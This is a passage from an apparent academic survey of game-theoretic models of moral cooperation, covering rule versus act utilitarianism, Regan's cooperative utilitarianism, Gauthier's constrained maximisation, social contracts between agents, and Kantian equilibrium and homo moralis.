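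The second stage is a noncooperative game because people's interests differ. Harsanyi treated the first stage as a cooperative game because everyone who chooses the code has the same goal, the highest expected social utility, so they can adopt one code together and treat it as binding. They need no bargaining solution because they have no opposed interests to settle. However, as Laslier points out, Harsanyi did not specify how people arrive at the code. In principle they might not need a process for this, since Harsanyi (1985) observes in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* that each person could compute the best rules alone. In practice, people disagree about how others would behave under a code, and those who would lose from it often know who they are.

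The same paper uses the model to distinguish act utilitarianism from rule utilitarianism. Under act utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the highest expected social utility in the existing situation. Under rule utilitarianism, the right act is the one that follows the best rule, meaning the rule that would yield the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations. An act utilitarian in effect skips the first stage and takes the strategies of other utilitarians as given, while a rule utilitarian assumes that they will all use the same strategy.

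*Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) describes a case in which at least 60 of 100 people must take part to produce a benefit worth 110, and each person who stays out produces 1 unit alone. The total is highest, at 150, if exactly 60 take part. Act utilitarians could reach this total, because each of the 60 is then essential and none of the other 40 would add anything by joining. But they could also all stay out, for a total of 100, because one person who joined alone would achieve nothing. Rule utilitarians who must all do the same thing would all take part and produce 110. If their rule can instead give each person the same probability of taking part, the best probability is about 70%, for an expected total of about 139. The shared rule prevents the group from getting stuck at 100, but it can't reliably produce 150.

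Harsanyi also doubted that act utilitarians could sustain practices such as promising. A promise helps people plan only if they expect the promiser to keep it, and act utilitarians break their promises whenever breaking them would have even slightly better results. In *On Preferences and Promises*, Regan (1985) replied with the case of two friends, Damon and Pythias, who agree in advance to have lunch on Monday. Damon wakes up that day with a mild hangover, cannot reach Pythias by telephone and goes back to bed. Regan thinks common sense would excuse him. Yet Pythias was right to set out, because the lunch was worth the trip even if there was only about a one-half chance that Damon would come.

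This seems a good answer for lunches, and Regan adds that banks and shops rely on reputation and the law whatever moral theory their customers hold. He admits that a puzzle remains. Damon and Pythias would each go because they expect the other to go. In one equilibrium each expects the other to go, and in another neither does. Whether talking can move act utilitarians between the two is an empirical question.

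### Two buttons and a theorem

Regan's best-known example has two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or leave it alone. Neither can influence the other. The numbers give the value of the resulting state of the world, which both agents want to maximize.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If Poof pushes, act utilitarianism requires Whiff to push, which yields 10 instead of 0. If Poof does not push, it requires Whiff not to push, which yields 6 instead of 0. The same holds for Poof. So both satisfy act utilitarianism if they both push, but also if neither does, because in either case each has done the best act available given what the other did. Regan proves that the best pattern of behaviour always satisfies act utilitarianism, but that worse patterns can satisfy it too. Selfishness does not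 explain the worse outcome, since Whiff and Poof want the same thing.

J. L. Mackie, who defended act utilitarianism, thought that rational people of goodwill would choose the better outcome in such cases. Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should both push, but act utilitarianism does not explain why, because it requires each of them only to do what is best given the other's act. In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) objects to taking other people's acts as given, because what people think they ought to do helps determine what they will do. Moral reasons therefore partly shape the circumstances an act utilitarian responds to.

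Arguing that agents in the same position must do the same thing, and that it is better for both to push, doesn't solve the problem either. Regan changes the numbers so that the result is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. The best outcome now requires two agents in identical positions to act differently. If each pushes with the same probability, they can expect at most 3.2, at a probability of 80%.

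Another proposed repair, which Regan attributes to Peter Singer and others, gives each participant an equal share of the credit for a joint benefit. This may be a reasonable way to divide credit after the event, but it is a poor guide to what to do, as Regan's test on the group of 100 shows. If 99 people are already taking part, the last would get credit for a hundredth of 110, or 1.1, and so under this rule ought to join, even though joining adds nothing and staying out would add 1. If the benefit is worth only 50 and 59 people are taking part, the sixtieth would get credit for less than 1 and so ought to stay out, even though joining would add 50.

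Regan therefore looked for a theory with a property he called adaptability. The agents who satisfy an adaptable theory, whoever and however many they are, together produce the best consequences they can, given how everyone else behaves. Act utilitarianism guarantees this for a single follower, but not for two. The rule "always push" guarantees it when both agents follow it, but a lone follower gets 0 when 6 was available.

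He uses the first button game to prove that a theory cannot be adaptable if it only specifies which acts an agent may perform.

1. Suppose that such a theory is adaptable, and that Poof does not push.
2. If Whiff satisfies the theory, he must do the best he can in this situation, so the only act the theory can allow him is not pushing. Since it makes no demand except about acts, he satisfies it simply by not pushing.
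3. The same is true of Poof when Whiff does not push.
4. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory. But together they get 6 when they could have had 10, so the theory is not adaptable after all.

Regan argues that the same reasoning applies to voting, paying taxes and saving scarce resources. It doesn't apply to a theory that requires something besides acts. In his deliberately silly example, if your partner does not push, you must not push either, and you must think of a higher number than your partner does. Two people cannot both think of the higher number, so they can both satisfy the theory only by pushing.

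Sobel (1985), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, complains that Regan never precisely defines which theories are concerned only with acts. Without that definition, it is uncertain whether the theorem covers every earlier version of utilitarianism, but the proof is unaffected.

### Finding the other cooperators

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, requires each agent to follow a procedure:

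1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best consequences.
2. Work out which other agents are also willing and well informed, and have correctly identified the willing agents.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving, or would respond.
4. Identify the best joint plan for the willing agents, given the behaviour of the rest.
5. Do one's own part in that plan.

If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff discovers this and doesn't push either. Whiff is then the only agent who satisfies the theory, and 6 is the best outcome he could have achieved. If both satisfy it, they recognise each other as partners and both push.

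Regan holds that cooperation depends on the partners' motives and beliefs as well as their acts. Partners must want the joint result, understand the situation and know that the others do too. They must also have no false beliefs about what the others believe. Suppose Poof is selfish and pushes only because he mistakenly believes that it will benefit him. Whiff pushes too, and they get 10, but Regan denies that they have cooperated.

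The hardest step is identifying the partners. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate but each takes the other for a non-cooperator, they end up at 6 again. To decide whether Poof is a partner, Whiff must decide whether Poof has correctly recognised Whiff as one, which depends on whether Whiff has correctly recognised Poof. Regan argues that Harsanyi overlooked the same difficulty. Harsanyi divided people into flexible agents, who adopt the best joint strategy, and rigid agents, whose behaviour the flexible agents must plan around, but he assumed that the flexible agents know who is who. If they don't, their instruction refers to itself, because each must first find out who else is following it.

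In his book, Regan constructed a finite procedure that avoids the circle, and proved that those who successfully follow it identify one another and nobody else. He agreed with Harsanyi that the conditions it assumes are "completely unreal". Harsanyi thought such coordination problems were rare and unimportant, but Regan saw one in every law that works only if enough people obey it, and even in a face-to-face agreement, where each side must still ask whether the other will keep it.

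Sobel's more damaging claim is that, for any one agent in a given situation, co-operative utilitarianism and act utilitarianism allow the same acts. Both theories require Whiff to push if Poof is going to push, and to refrain if Poof isn't. If he is right, nobody can prefer Regan's theory as a better guide to action. It does add a reason to say that something has gone wrong when both agents hold back. Sobel mentions a simpler way to get this result, from a review by Earl Conee. Conee's theory imposes act-utilitarian duties on groups as well as individuals, so in the outcome worth 6, Whiff and Poof have failed in their duty as a pair, even though neither has failed alone. This group duty requires no procedure for finding partners, but it also gives Whiff no instruction he could follow by himself.

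The definition of adaptability is also limited because it counts the consequences of the acts people choose but not any other effects of the procedure they use to choose them. The theory would therefore still be adaptable even if a mind-reader punished everyone who reasoned in Regan's way. Sachs (2004) argues that even a consequentialist theory that escapes Regan's theorem cannot guarantee the best consequences when everyone satisfies it.

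A reader of an online summary, *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, questioned the method of assessment. The reader argued that anyone choosing a theory to live by should look at the results for agents who reliably apply it, because other people will anticipate their behaviour and respond to it. Results for agents who merely happen to do what the theory recommends are, in the reader's view, much less useful. The summary's writer replied that the aim was instead to find the theory that best expresses the core idea of consequentialism.

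### Constrained maximisation

Unlike Whiff and Poof, the soldiers at the mountain pass want different things. David Gauthier's bargaining rule divides the gains from an agreement, but he also had to explain why selfish agents would keep the agreement. In *Morals by Agreement*, he argued that they should change how they choose. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most, given what the others do. A constrained maximiser does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial joint strategy if it expects to gain more this way than if everyone acted separately. Otherwise it behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Constrained maximisers therefore cooperate with each other in the soldiers' dilemma and defect against anyone they expect to defect.

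If agents can see each other's dispositions, choosing a disposition leads to the following payoffs, with the row agent's number first.

| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A constrained maximiser never does worse than a straightforward one, and it does better when it meets another constrained maximiser. No agent gets the chance to take 3 points from a cooperator, because nobody cooperates with an agent who would take them.

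Real people are harder to read, and Gauthier allowed for this. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for a partner and loses out. Whenever agents neither cooperate nor exploit each other, both defect and get 1. The average payoffs are then:

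constrained = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward = 1 + 2*rq*

It pays to be constrained when

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*

When half the population are constrained, they do better than straightforward agents only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise a partner as to be fooled. If the probability of recognising a partner, *p*, is 0.8 and the probability of being fooled, *q*, is 0.2, constrained agents average 1.3 and straightforward agents 1.2. When only a fifth are constrained, they must be more than six times as likely to recognise a partner as to be fooled, and the same probabilities give them an average of 1, against 1.08 for straightforward agents. Constrained maximisation is therefore hard to start. With these values, it becomes worthwhile only once more than a third of the population have adopted it.

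Sobel notes that models like Gauthier's have a circularity similar to Regan's, since each agent cooperates only if the other would. The philosopher Peter Danielson faced this problem directly in *Artificial Morality* (1992), because he wrote the agents as computer programs that could inspect each other. If each program decides by working out what the other would do, neither ever finishes. Programs can avoid this by comparing their texts and cooperating with exact copies of themselves, but such a program would also defect against a cooperator whose code was written differently.

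Danielson also found a rival to the constrained maximiser. His conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when the other agent's cooperation depends on its own, so it exploits agents who cooperate with everyone. In the soldiers' dilemma, the row agent gets the following payoffs.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Conditional | Reciprocal |
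|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional one against every opponent, and better against unconditional cooperators. In a population with equal numbers of all four types, it averages 2, the conditional cooperator 1.75, the defector 1.5 and the unconditional cooperator 1. This is a problem for Gauthier, because he recommended constraint on the grounds that it benefits the agent, and by the same standard an agent should drop the constraint whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator.

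The more common objection is that a disposition can be useful without making every act that follows from it rational. Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, and the first farmer's crop ripens earlier. Once the second has helped to bring it in, the first has nothing to gain by returning the favour. Being disposed to return it was useful because it secured the help, but that doesn't make returning it rational for someone who cares only about their own crop. Derek Parfit gave the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that a robber's threats will not work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

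Gauthier replied that whether a choice is rational depends on the disposition behind it. If no other disposition would have served the farmer better, the choices that express this one are rational, even those that leave the farmer worse off at the time. By the same reasoning, if it is rational to be disposed to retaliate because this usually deters attack, then it is also rational to retaliate after deterrence has failed, however disastrous that would be. Gauthier at first accepted this implication, but in the 1990s he revised the theory so that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent still does better than if it had never adopted the plan.

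The farmer who returns the favour passes this test, because a harvest with help is better than one without, even after giving a day's work in return, but someone whose threat has failed does not pass. The revision plausibly separates the two cases, though anyone who thinks a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still affect will remain unconvinced.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

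Group members who do not trust each other's dispositions can change the game instead of relying on them. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, ask when selfish agents would all agree to such a change. Their social contract is a scheme of rewards and fines that must meet three conditions. Selfish play in the new game must score as high on a chosen moral objective as the best outcome of the original game. The scheme may only redistribute what the game produces. Each agent must expect to do at least as well in the new game as in the original.

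They prove that such a contract exists for every game if the objective is total welfare. The proof assumes that agents can transfer payoffs like money and that they all know how each of them would play the original game. In the best outcome, the contract gives each agent what it would have received without a contract, plus an equal share of the surplus. In the soldiers' dilemma, selfish play gives each soldier 1 and mutual cooperation adds a surplus of 2, so each soldier gets 2 when both cooperate. The contract splits the total from every other outcome in the same proportions, so each soldier gets 1.5 if one defects and 1 if both do, which makes cooperation dominant. An agent that averages the two payoffs would use the same numbers, but under the contract the agents actually receive them.

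The recipe in the proof doesn't make the best action dominant in every game. Suppose Whiff and Poof divide the value of each outcome equally and neither would push without a contract. The recipe then leaves their payoffs unchanged, so it remains an equilibrium for neither to push, with each earning 3. Pushing becomes dominant if the contract instead makes anyone who doesn't push pay 4 to the other. An agent that pushes then gets 5 if the other pushes and 4 if it doesn't, while an agent that doesn't push gets −4 and 3. Such fines can make the theorem hold in general, because an agent's own action doesn't affect the fines it receives from others. But the agents must be able to pay more than they earn in the game.

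Total welfare is a special case. Davoust and Rovatsos call another objective significantly different if it ranks some pair of outcomes in the opposite order from the total. They prove that for every such objective, some games have no contract that meets all three conditions. Suppose the moral objective is to raise the lowest payoff, and the first of two agents alone chooses between payoffs of (10, 0) and (4, 4). It will choose (10, 0). A successful contract would have to give the second agent at least 4 out of a total of at most 10, leaving the first with at most 6, so the first would refuse to sign. A change that raises the total, by contrast, always produces enough to compensate anyone who loses from it.

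A contract can usually achieve a partial improvement. If selfish play does not already maximise the total, and the objective rises when at least some agent gains, the contract can use the surplus to raise the objective. Their last theorem shows that the improvement may be tiny. If a third option, (10.1, −0.2), is added to the example, the first agent prefers it, and its total is 0.1 below the maximum. The best possible contract then raises the second agent's payoff from −0.2 to −0.1, although an outcome that gives both agents 4 is available.

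A contract that needs everyone's consent starts from what each agent would get without it, as in the dispute between Luke and Matthew, so it cannot take anything away from an agent who does well without rules. Harsanyi's first stage does not have this restriction, because its participants want the highest social utility even if they lose by it. His model can therefore recommend codes that real people would reject.

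Davoust and Rovatsos had software agents in mind. Such agents could show each other their programs, which makes it more plausible that they all know how the original game would go. Technical mechanisms could also enforce short-lived agreements between them. But if the agents all overestimate what they would get without a contract, the surplus may be too small to persuade them to accept one.

### Searching for a code

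Neither approach provides a way to find a good code when there are too many possible codes to compare one by one. A 2024 proposal would search for one by computer. It starts from agents with quite different goals, such as making a profit and preserving wildlife, so that they are in effect playing different games. A code limits what each agent may do to pursue its goal. The computer would search for an equilibrium over codes instead of strategies, meaning a code that agents have no reason to abandon for another, even though they may use very different strategies within it.

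The experiments would take place in a simulated world where agents can trade, communicate, form groups and fight. Each agent would belong to a group with a fixed code, written in a formal language so that a program could detect violations. The agents would learn by trial and error to pursue their own goals within the code, while a slower process would vary the codes and select those of the most successful groups. As in Harsanyi's model, the choice of a code would depend on how self-interested agents behave under it, including any loopholes they find.

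The proposal describes these experiments but reports no results. The choice of score could matter a great deal, because a group might do well under a code that protected its members and let them rob everyone else.

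## What follows if agents ask "what if everyone did that?"

Harsanyi's rule utilitarians look for the rule that is best for society as a whole. An agent can also ask the narrower question of what it would get if everyone did what it is about to do. Roemer builds this question into the equilibrium concept, while Alger and Weibull build it into the payoffs.

### Two ways to universalise

The simplest version of Roemer's Kantian equilibrium compares only the outcomes in which all agents do the same thing, and picks the best, such as mutual cooperation in the soldiers' dilemma. If agents may randomise, they all use the same probabilities, and the result can be odd, as in a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter that Istrate discusses. Each of 20 people may send in their name, and a person who does so wins a prize only if nobody else does. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. The best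 common strategy is for each person to send their name with probability 1/20, but even then someone wins only about 38% of the time.

Roemer holds that cooperators have ordinary preferences but optimise differently, and that this is not irrational. In his view, people don't need altruism to cooperate.

Alger and Weibull's agent, which they call *homo moralis*, plays Nash equilibrium with altered payoffs. If it chooses *x* and the other agent chooses *y*, its moral payoff is

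*w*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*)

Here π is the agent's own material payoff, and κ is its degree of morality, from 0 to 1. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it considers only what it would get if both acted alike. In the dilemma, the formula gives these values.

| Own action, other's action | Actual payoff | Payoff if both acted alike | Moral payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
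| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | 2κ |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 1 | 3 − 2κ |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 2 exceeds 3 − 2κ. Against a defector, it is better when 2κ exceeds 1. Both conditions hold once κ passes one half, and cooperation is then dominant. (Istrate writes that *homo moralis* acts selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma at every κ below 1, but the formula does not bear this out.)

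The threshold for α, the altruist's weight on the other player's payoff, was also one half, but only because of the numbers in this matrix. Alger and Weibull show that the altruist compares the gain from exploiting a cooperator with the loss this causes the cooperator. The universaliser compares the same gain with how much worse it would do if both defected. If exploiting a cooperator paid 10, mutual cooperation 8, mutual defection 4 and cooperating alone 0, an altruist would cooperate with a cooperator from α = 1/4 and a universaliser from κ = 1/3.

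With more than two agents, *homo moralis* imagines that each of the others independently copies its strategy with probability κ. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) describes this as generalising Kant's idea from what would be right if all others acted like you to what would be right if some did. The imagined scenario only expresses how the agent ranks strategies, so the agent need not believe that anyone will copy it.

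Salonia connects the two approaches by proving that the simple Kantian equilibria of a game are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria between agents with κ = 1. Salonia also argues that no observation could show that two people have the same preferences but optimise differently, because in choice theory people who choose differently in the same situation have different preferences.

### Leaving a bad convention

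Altruism and universalising lead to different choices in Regan's two-button game, if each agent receives 10 when both push, 6 when neither does and 0 otherwise. If Poof isn't pushing, an altruistic Whiff won't push either, however large α is, because pushing would reduce both payoffs from 6 to 0. A universalising Whiff values pushing at 10κ and not pushing at 6, and so pushes once κ exceeds 0.6. Two such agents both push and get 10 each.

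A universaliser can also leave everyone worse off. In a four-agent version of the game, an agent that pushes gets 10 for every other agent that pushes, and an agent that holds back gets 6 for every other agent that holds back. Three of the agents are selfish and hold back. The fourth has κ = 0.7 and pushes alone. It gets nothing, and the other three get 12 each instead of the 18 they would get if it held back too. This is an equilibrium, since a selfish agent who joined the universaliser would get only 10. An altruist in the universaliser's position would have held back.

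But universalisers can also start a movement. In a large population, an agent switches to the better action when the share of others who have already switched reaches

(*b* − κ*a*) / ((1 − κ)(*a* + *b*))

where *a* is the payoff from matching on the better action and *b* from matching on the worse. With payoffs of 10 and 6, a selfish agent waits for 37.5% of the others and an agent with κ = 0.3 for about 27%. An agent with κ above 0.6 doesn't wait at all. Whether the movement spreads depends on the agents in between. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, five people out of 100 switch at once and the process stops at 21, because everyone left is waiting for at least 22. In another, only one person starts, but the others' thresholds are more spread out and all 100 have switched after six rounds.

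### When moral agents cooperate less

When the same two agents play a dilemma repeatedly, even selfish agents can cooperate. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. This works if they are patient enough. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. In the soldiers' dilemma, selfish agents need a discount factor of at least 0.5. Altruists with α = 1/4 need only 0.29, and universalisers with κ = 1/4 need 0.33, because both are less tempted to defect.

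With other payoffs, moral concern makes it impossible to sustain cooperation in this way. Suppose exploiting a cooperator pays 10, mutual cooperation 6, mutual defection 2 and lone cooperation 0. Selfish agents again need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain cooperation. If both agents have an α of 0.4, each values exploiting a cooperator at 10 and mutual cooperation at 8.4, so each will cooperate only under threat of punishment. But each values cooperating with a defector at 4 and mutual defection at 2.8, so neither would punish a defector by defecting.

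Universalisers with κ = 0.4 have the same problem. They value exploiting at 6.8 and cooperating at 6, and they value forgiving at 2.4 and punishing at 2. Alger and Weibull's own conditions imply that universalisers with κ between one third and one half cannot cooperate in games with payoffs like these, although they conclude that universalisers of any degree can.

Moral concern can also make punishment too mild. Alger and Weibull revisit a model by Bernheim and Stark in which two people repeatedly share goods. Agents who care about each other, or who universalise, still treat each other fairly well after cooperation breaks down, so they have less reason to fear a breakdown. In a numerical example, selfish agents can cooperate if the discount factor is at least about 0.25. An α of 1/9 raises this minimum by 40%, and universalisers must be somewhat more patient than altruists with the same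 α.

The outcome also depends on which decision an agent universalises. *How Important Are IEAs for Mitigation* (Eichner and Pethig, 2024) models countries that first decide whether to join a climate treaty and then choose their emissions. Selfish countries form a treaty with three members. If countries universalise only their emissions, even a small κ breaks up this treaty. If they universalise only the decision to join, membership grows with κ until every country belongs. When κ is the same for both decisions and fairly low, no treaty is stable. Countries still do better as κ rises because each cuts emissions on its own, so a shrinking treaty is weak evidence that morality has done harm.

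### Reasoning alike and reasoning as a team

Istrate points out that two other lines of research led to the same solution for simple symmetric games. One is superrationality, Hofstadter's idea that if reasoning leads to an answer, everyone in the same position will find it. Two superrational soldiers know they will do the same thing, so each only has to compare 2 with 1. The other is team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and others developed. An agent asks "what should we do?", works out the best plan for the group and does its own part.

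Superrationality, *homo moralis* and team reasoning can lead to different choices when agents reason differently or can take different roles. A superrational soldier has no reason to stay beside someone who reasons differently, whereas a *homo moralis* soldier with κ above one half stays anyway. Team reasoning allows agents to take different roles. In Regan's modified game, where the best outcome requires exactly one agent to push, a team could appoint one and get 4, while universalisers who must act alike can expect at most 3.2.

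A common objection to all such reasoning is that my staying at my post doesn't make you stay at yours. Istrate reports Jon Elster's charge that Kantian optimisation rests on magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence what is outside their control. The charge doesn't fit Salonia's model, where a universaliser has ordinary beliefs about what others will do but also cares about something else. It is a stronger objection to superrationality, which needs some link between the agents' choices. Tomasik, in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative*, thinks the clearest defence of "if everyone did that" reasoning comes from non-causal decision theories, which consider more than what an act causes, such as what my choice indicates about the choices of people who reason as I do.

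Even agents who accept the principle may be unable to apply it. Suppose three agents want to meet and there are four equally good places. All four satisfy "Go where it would be best for everyone to go", and if each agent chooses one at random, they all meet only one time in 16. Istrate proves that this is the worst case. When *k* agents each choose among *r* equally good actions with equal probability, their expected payoff is divided by at most *r* to the power *k* − 1, which is 16 here.

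Finding the best common strategy can also be very hard. In one game, two players each name a member of a large club, and both win 1 if the two people named know each other. They win nothing if they name the same person. The best common strategy is to find the largest set of members who all know one another and name one of them at random. If the set has *k* members, the players win with probability 1 − 1/*k*. Computing the best strategy would therefore reveal the size of the largest such set, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding that size. Istrate uses this link to prove that finding mixed Kantian equilibria is NP-hard even in symmetric two-player games.

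### What counts as the same action

So far every agent has had the same options and the same payoffs. Now suppose two friends want to spend an evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a football match. If they go to the same event, the friend who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get nothing.

If "the same action" means the same venue, the first friend would have everyone go to the concert and the second would have everyone go to the match, so no Kantian equilibrium exists. If each acts on their own answer, they spend the evening apart. Salonia explains that Roemer would relabel the actions as "do my favourite thing" and "do my least favourite thing", which makes the game symmetric by changing only the names of the actions. The best common strategy is then for each to toss a coin privately, which gives each friend an expected payoff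 of 0.75.

Alger and Weibull suggest a different fix. Each agent imagines not knowing which role it will have and chooses a plan that covers both. For the friends, the plan "go to the concert whichever friend I am" is worth 1.5 on average, and so is the equivalent plan for the match. Either outcome is efficient, but one friend gets twice as much as the other, and the friends still have to settle on the same plan.

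This repair makes large assumptions. The agent must treat its own role as an accident, give each role equal weight and compare payoffs across people. Harsanyi's veil of ignorance requires the same, and these assumptions supply much of the moral content before any universalising begins. Suppose the first of two agents alone chooses between payoffs of (10, 0) and (4, 4). A universaliser who imagines an equal chance of being either agent compares 10 with 4 + 4κ, exactly as an altruist with α = κ does. More generally, Laslier proves that any equilibrium in pure strategies between universalisers who symmetrise the roles in this way is also an equilibrium between altruists. The converse is false, since altruists can get stuck at 6 in the button game.

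Roemer's own method for unequal agents applies when actions are quantities, such as hours worked or fish caught. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, agents can do different amounts, but none would want everyone to scale their action up or down by the same factor. Roemer (2012) shows in *Kantian optimization* that Kantian equilibria are more efficient than selfish ones in simple models where people's actions affect each other, as when they overuse a common resource.

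If nobody contributes anything, doubling everyone's contribution changes nothing, so contributing nothing passes the test. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, show how much the results depend on the point from which contributions are scaled. Suppose two people contribute *x*₁ and *x*₂ to a public good, and each gets the total, *x*₁ + *x*₂, minus half the square of their own contribution. A selfish person contributes 1 whatever the other does, but the best amount for both to contribute is 2. Two selfish people get 1.5 each, while two Kantians get 2 each if they reach the equilibrium where both contribute 2 rather than the one where both contribute nothing.

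When a Kantian meets a selfish partner, the result depends on the baseline. If the Kantian scales whole contributions, it contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, while the partner gets 2.12. If it scales only the part above the selfish level of 1, the partner's extra contribution is zero and stays zero under any scaling. The Kantian then has no reason to contribute extra either, and both get 1.5. The Kantian does use the same test with everyone, as Sloev and Lianos stress, but in this game the selfish baseline makes it behave much like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who cooperates only with its own kind. This baseline also removes the free-rider's advantage, which matters for whether the Kantian type can survive. The scaling test can't be used to decide whether a duty to contribute starts from nothing or from what a selfish person would do anyway, because that is a moral question.

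Salonia proposes to measure sameness in utility instead. Each agent starts from its best possible outcome and asks what would happen if the others gave up as much utility as it does. The result then doesn't depend on how the actions are named, and in symmetric games the optimal actions are also optimal for an ordinary universaliser with κ = 1. For the two friends, this approach gives the private coin toss, so it can be inefficient. It also requires comparing one person's sacrifice with another's. Salonia replies that every version needs some comparison of this kind, citing Sher's *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020), which points out that Roemer's versions need a scale of actions common to all players. For example, a scale based on hours treats an extra hour of heavy lifting as the same for a strong worker and a frail one, even though their contributions are hardly the same.

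Istrate proposes universalising a procedure. The friends could each toss a coin and tell each other the result, then go to the concert if the coins land the same way and to the match if they don't. Both follow the same program, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. In Hofstadter's puzzle, a similar program makes sure that exactly one of the 20 people sends in a name. But with no limit on shared random signals, any lottery over efficient outcomes would count as Kantian, including one in which a particular soldier always stays to die while the other escapes. Istrate therefore restricts how programs may use an agent's identity, and defines the concept only for games with a certain symmetry. He doubts that a general and practical version exists, and offers simpler substitutes that a computer can find quickly, such as maximising the expected payoff of the worst-off agent.

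### Axioms for a universaliser

Salonia's main theorem gives five axioms that someone's choices must satisfy for the universalising formula to describe them. A person whose choices satisfy these axioms acts as though maximising a weighted sum of ordinary expected utility and the expected utility if the others acted equivalently. The theorem does not specify what "equivalently" means, so it covers *homo moralis* and Roemer's simple and multiplicative versions as special cases.

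Salonia's distinctive axiom weakens a standard condition called independence. Under independence, someone who prefers pushing a button to not pushing it should also prefer pushing for certain to any lottery between the two. A universaliser can violate this: in Regan's modified game, an agent with κ = 1 values pushing at 3 and not pushing at 0, but values pushing with probability 80% at 3.2. The axiom requires independence only among actions that the agent universalises to the same thing. Experimenters could look for violations of independence, which would be more direct evidence of universalising than cooperation is, since altruists cooperate too.

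Another example shows why no ranking of material outcomes can replace the formula. Two people each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise both get 0. A universaliser always chooses left. If she thinks her partner is equally likely to choose left or middle, choosing left over middle means taking an even chance of 1 over a certain 0. If she thinks her partner is equally likely to choose middle or right, the same choice means taking a certain 0 over an even chance of 1, which reverses her first ranking of the outcomes.

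### Whether the test is Kant's

Under Kant's formula of universal law, people should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that they can at the same time will as a universal law. Agents who follow it ask whether they can imagine, without contradiction, a world in which everyone acts on the maxim. Someone who borrows money on a false promise cannot, because nobody would believe such promises in that world. On one interpretation, an act is wrong if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) warns against a common misreading, in which agents ask whether they would *want* others to act as they do.

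On this reading, Kant's test agrees with the economists' test in the soldiers' dilemma. A soldier flees to escape, but if both flee, the enemy captures both, which defeats the purpose of fleeing. The tests disagree in the button game. If Whiff holds back to get 6, and everyone holds back, he still gets 6. This still achieves his purpose, so Kant's test permits holding back, although a strong universaliser rejects it. Kant's test sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, while the economists' versions select the act with the highest payoff.

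Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees raised another difference between Roemer and Kant in a 2020 symposium on Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*. Roemer's theory picks an action in a game, while Kant's imperative concerns the maxim behind the action. Roemer presumes that they are right in his reply, *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020).

In the dilemma, each player gets 2 if everyone follows "always cooperate" or if everyone follows "cooperate with those who will cooperate too". Asking "what if everyone did that?" therefore cannot distinguish the two maxims, although a selfish agent can exploit only the first. Tomasik similarly finds that the test's verdict depends on which maxim one has in mind.

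The name "Kantian" matters less if the procedure has its own justification. Sloev and Lianos say Roemer and his critics disagree about whether Kantian optimisation is rational or depends on motives beyond material gain. Roemer admits he has been ambiguous about whether it is a moral approach or, in some situations, a rational one. Neither answer is easy to defend. If it is rational for a self-interested agent, its defenders need to explain why that agent should give up the extra point from defecting on a cooperator. If it is moral, the good results of universal cooperation don't yet show why someone should cooperate when others won't.

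The question "what would I get if everyone did that?" also leaves out everyone who isn't playing. Two shops that compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperate" means keeping prices high. Selfish owners undercut each other, while universalising owners with a high enough κ collude, and their customers pay more. Salonia's theorem allows the payoffs that an agent universalises to include concern for other people. An owner who cared enough about the customers would keep prices low, but because of that concern rather than because of universalising.

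## Proofs about which principles survive selection

So far the modeller has decided which agents are selfish and which are moral. Some economists and philosophers ask instead which types would remain in a population if agents with higher material payoffs had more children or more imitators. Moral types might well disappear, since a moral soldier who stays at his post dies while a selfish one runs away.

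### Choosing by one payoff, surviving by another

Older evolutionary models treat each agent as programmed to take a certain action. In the indirect evolutionary approach, as Alger (2023) explains in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, agents inherit preferences instead. They understand the game, choose actions according to their moral payoffs and reach a Nash equilibrium. Their material payoffs in that equilibrium then determine which preferences, or types, spread. A type is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, agents with that type earn higher material payoffs than any small group of entrants with a different type.

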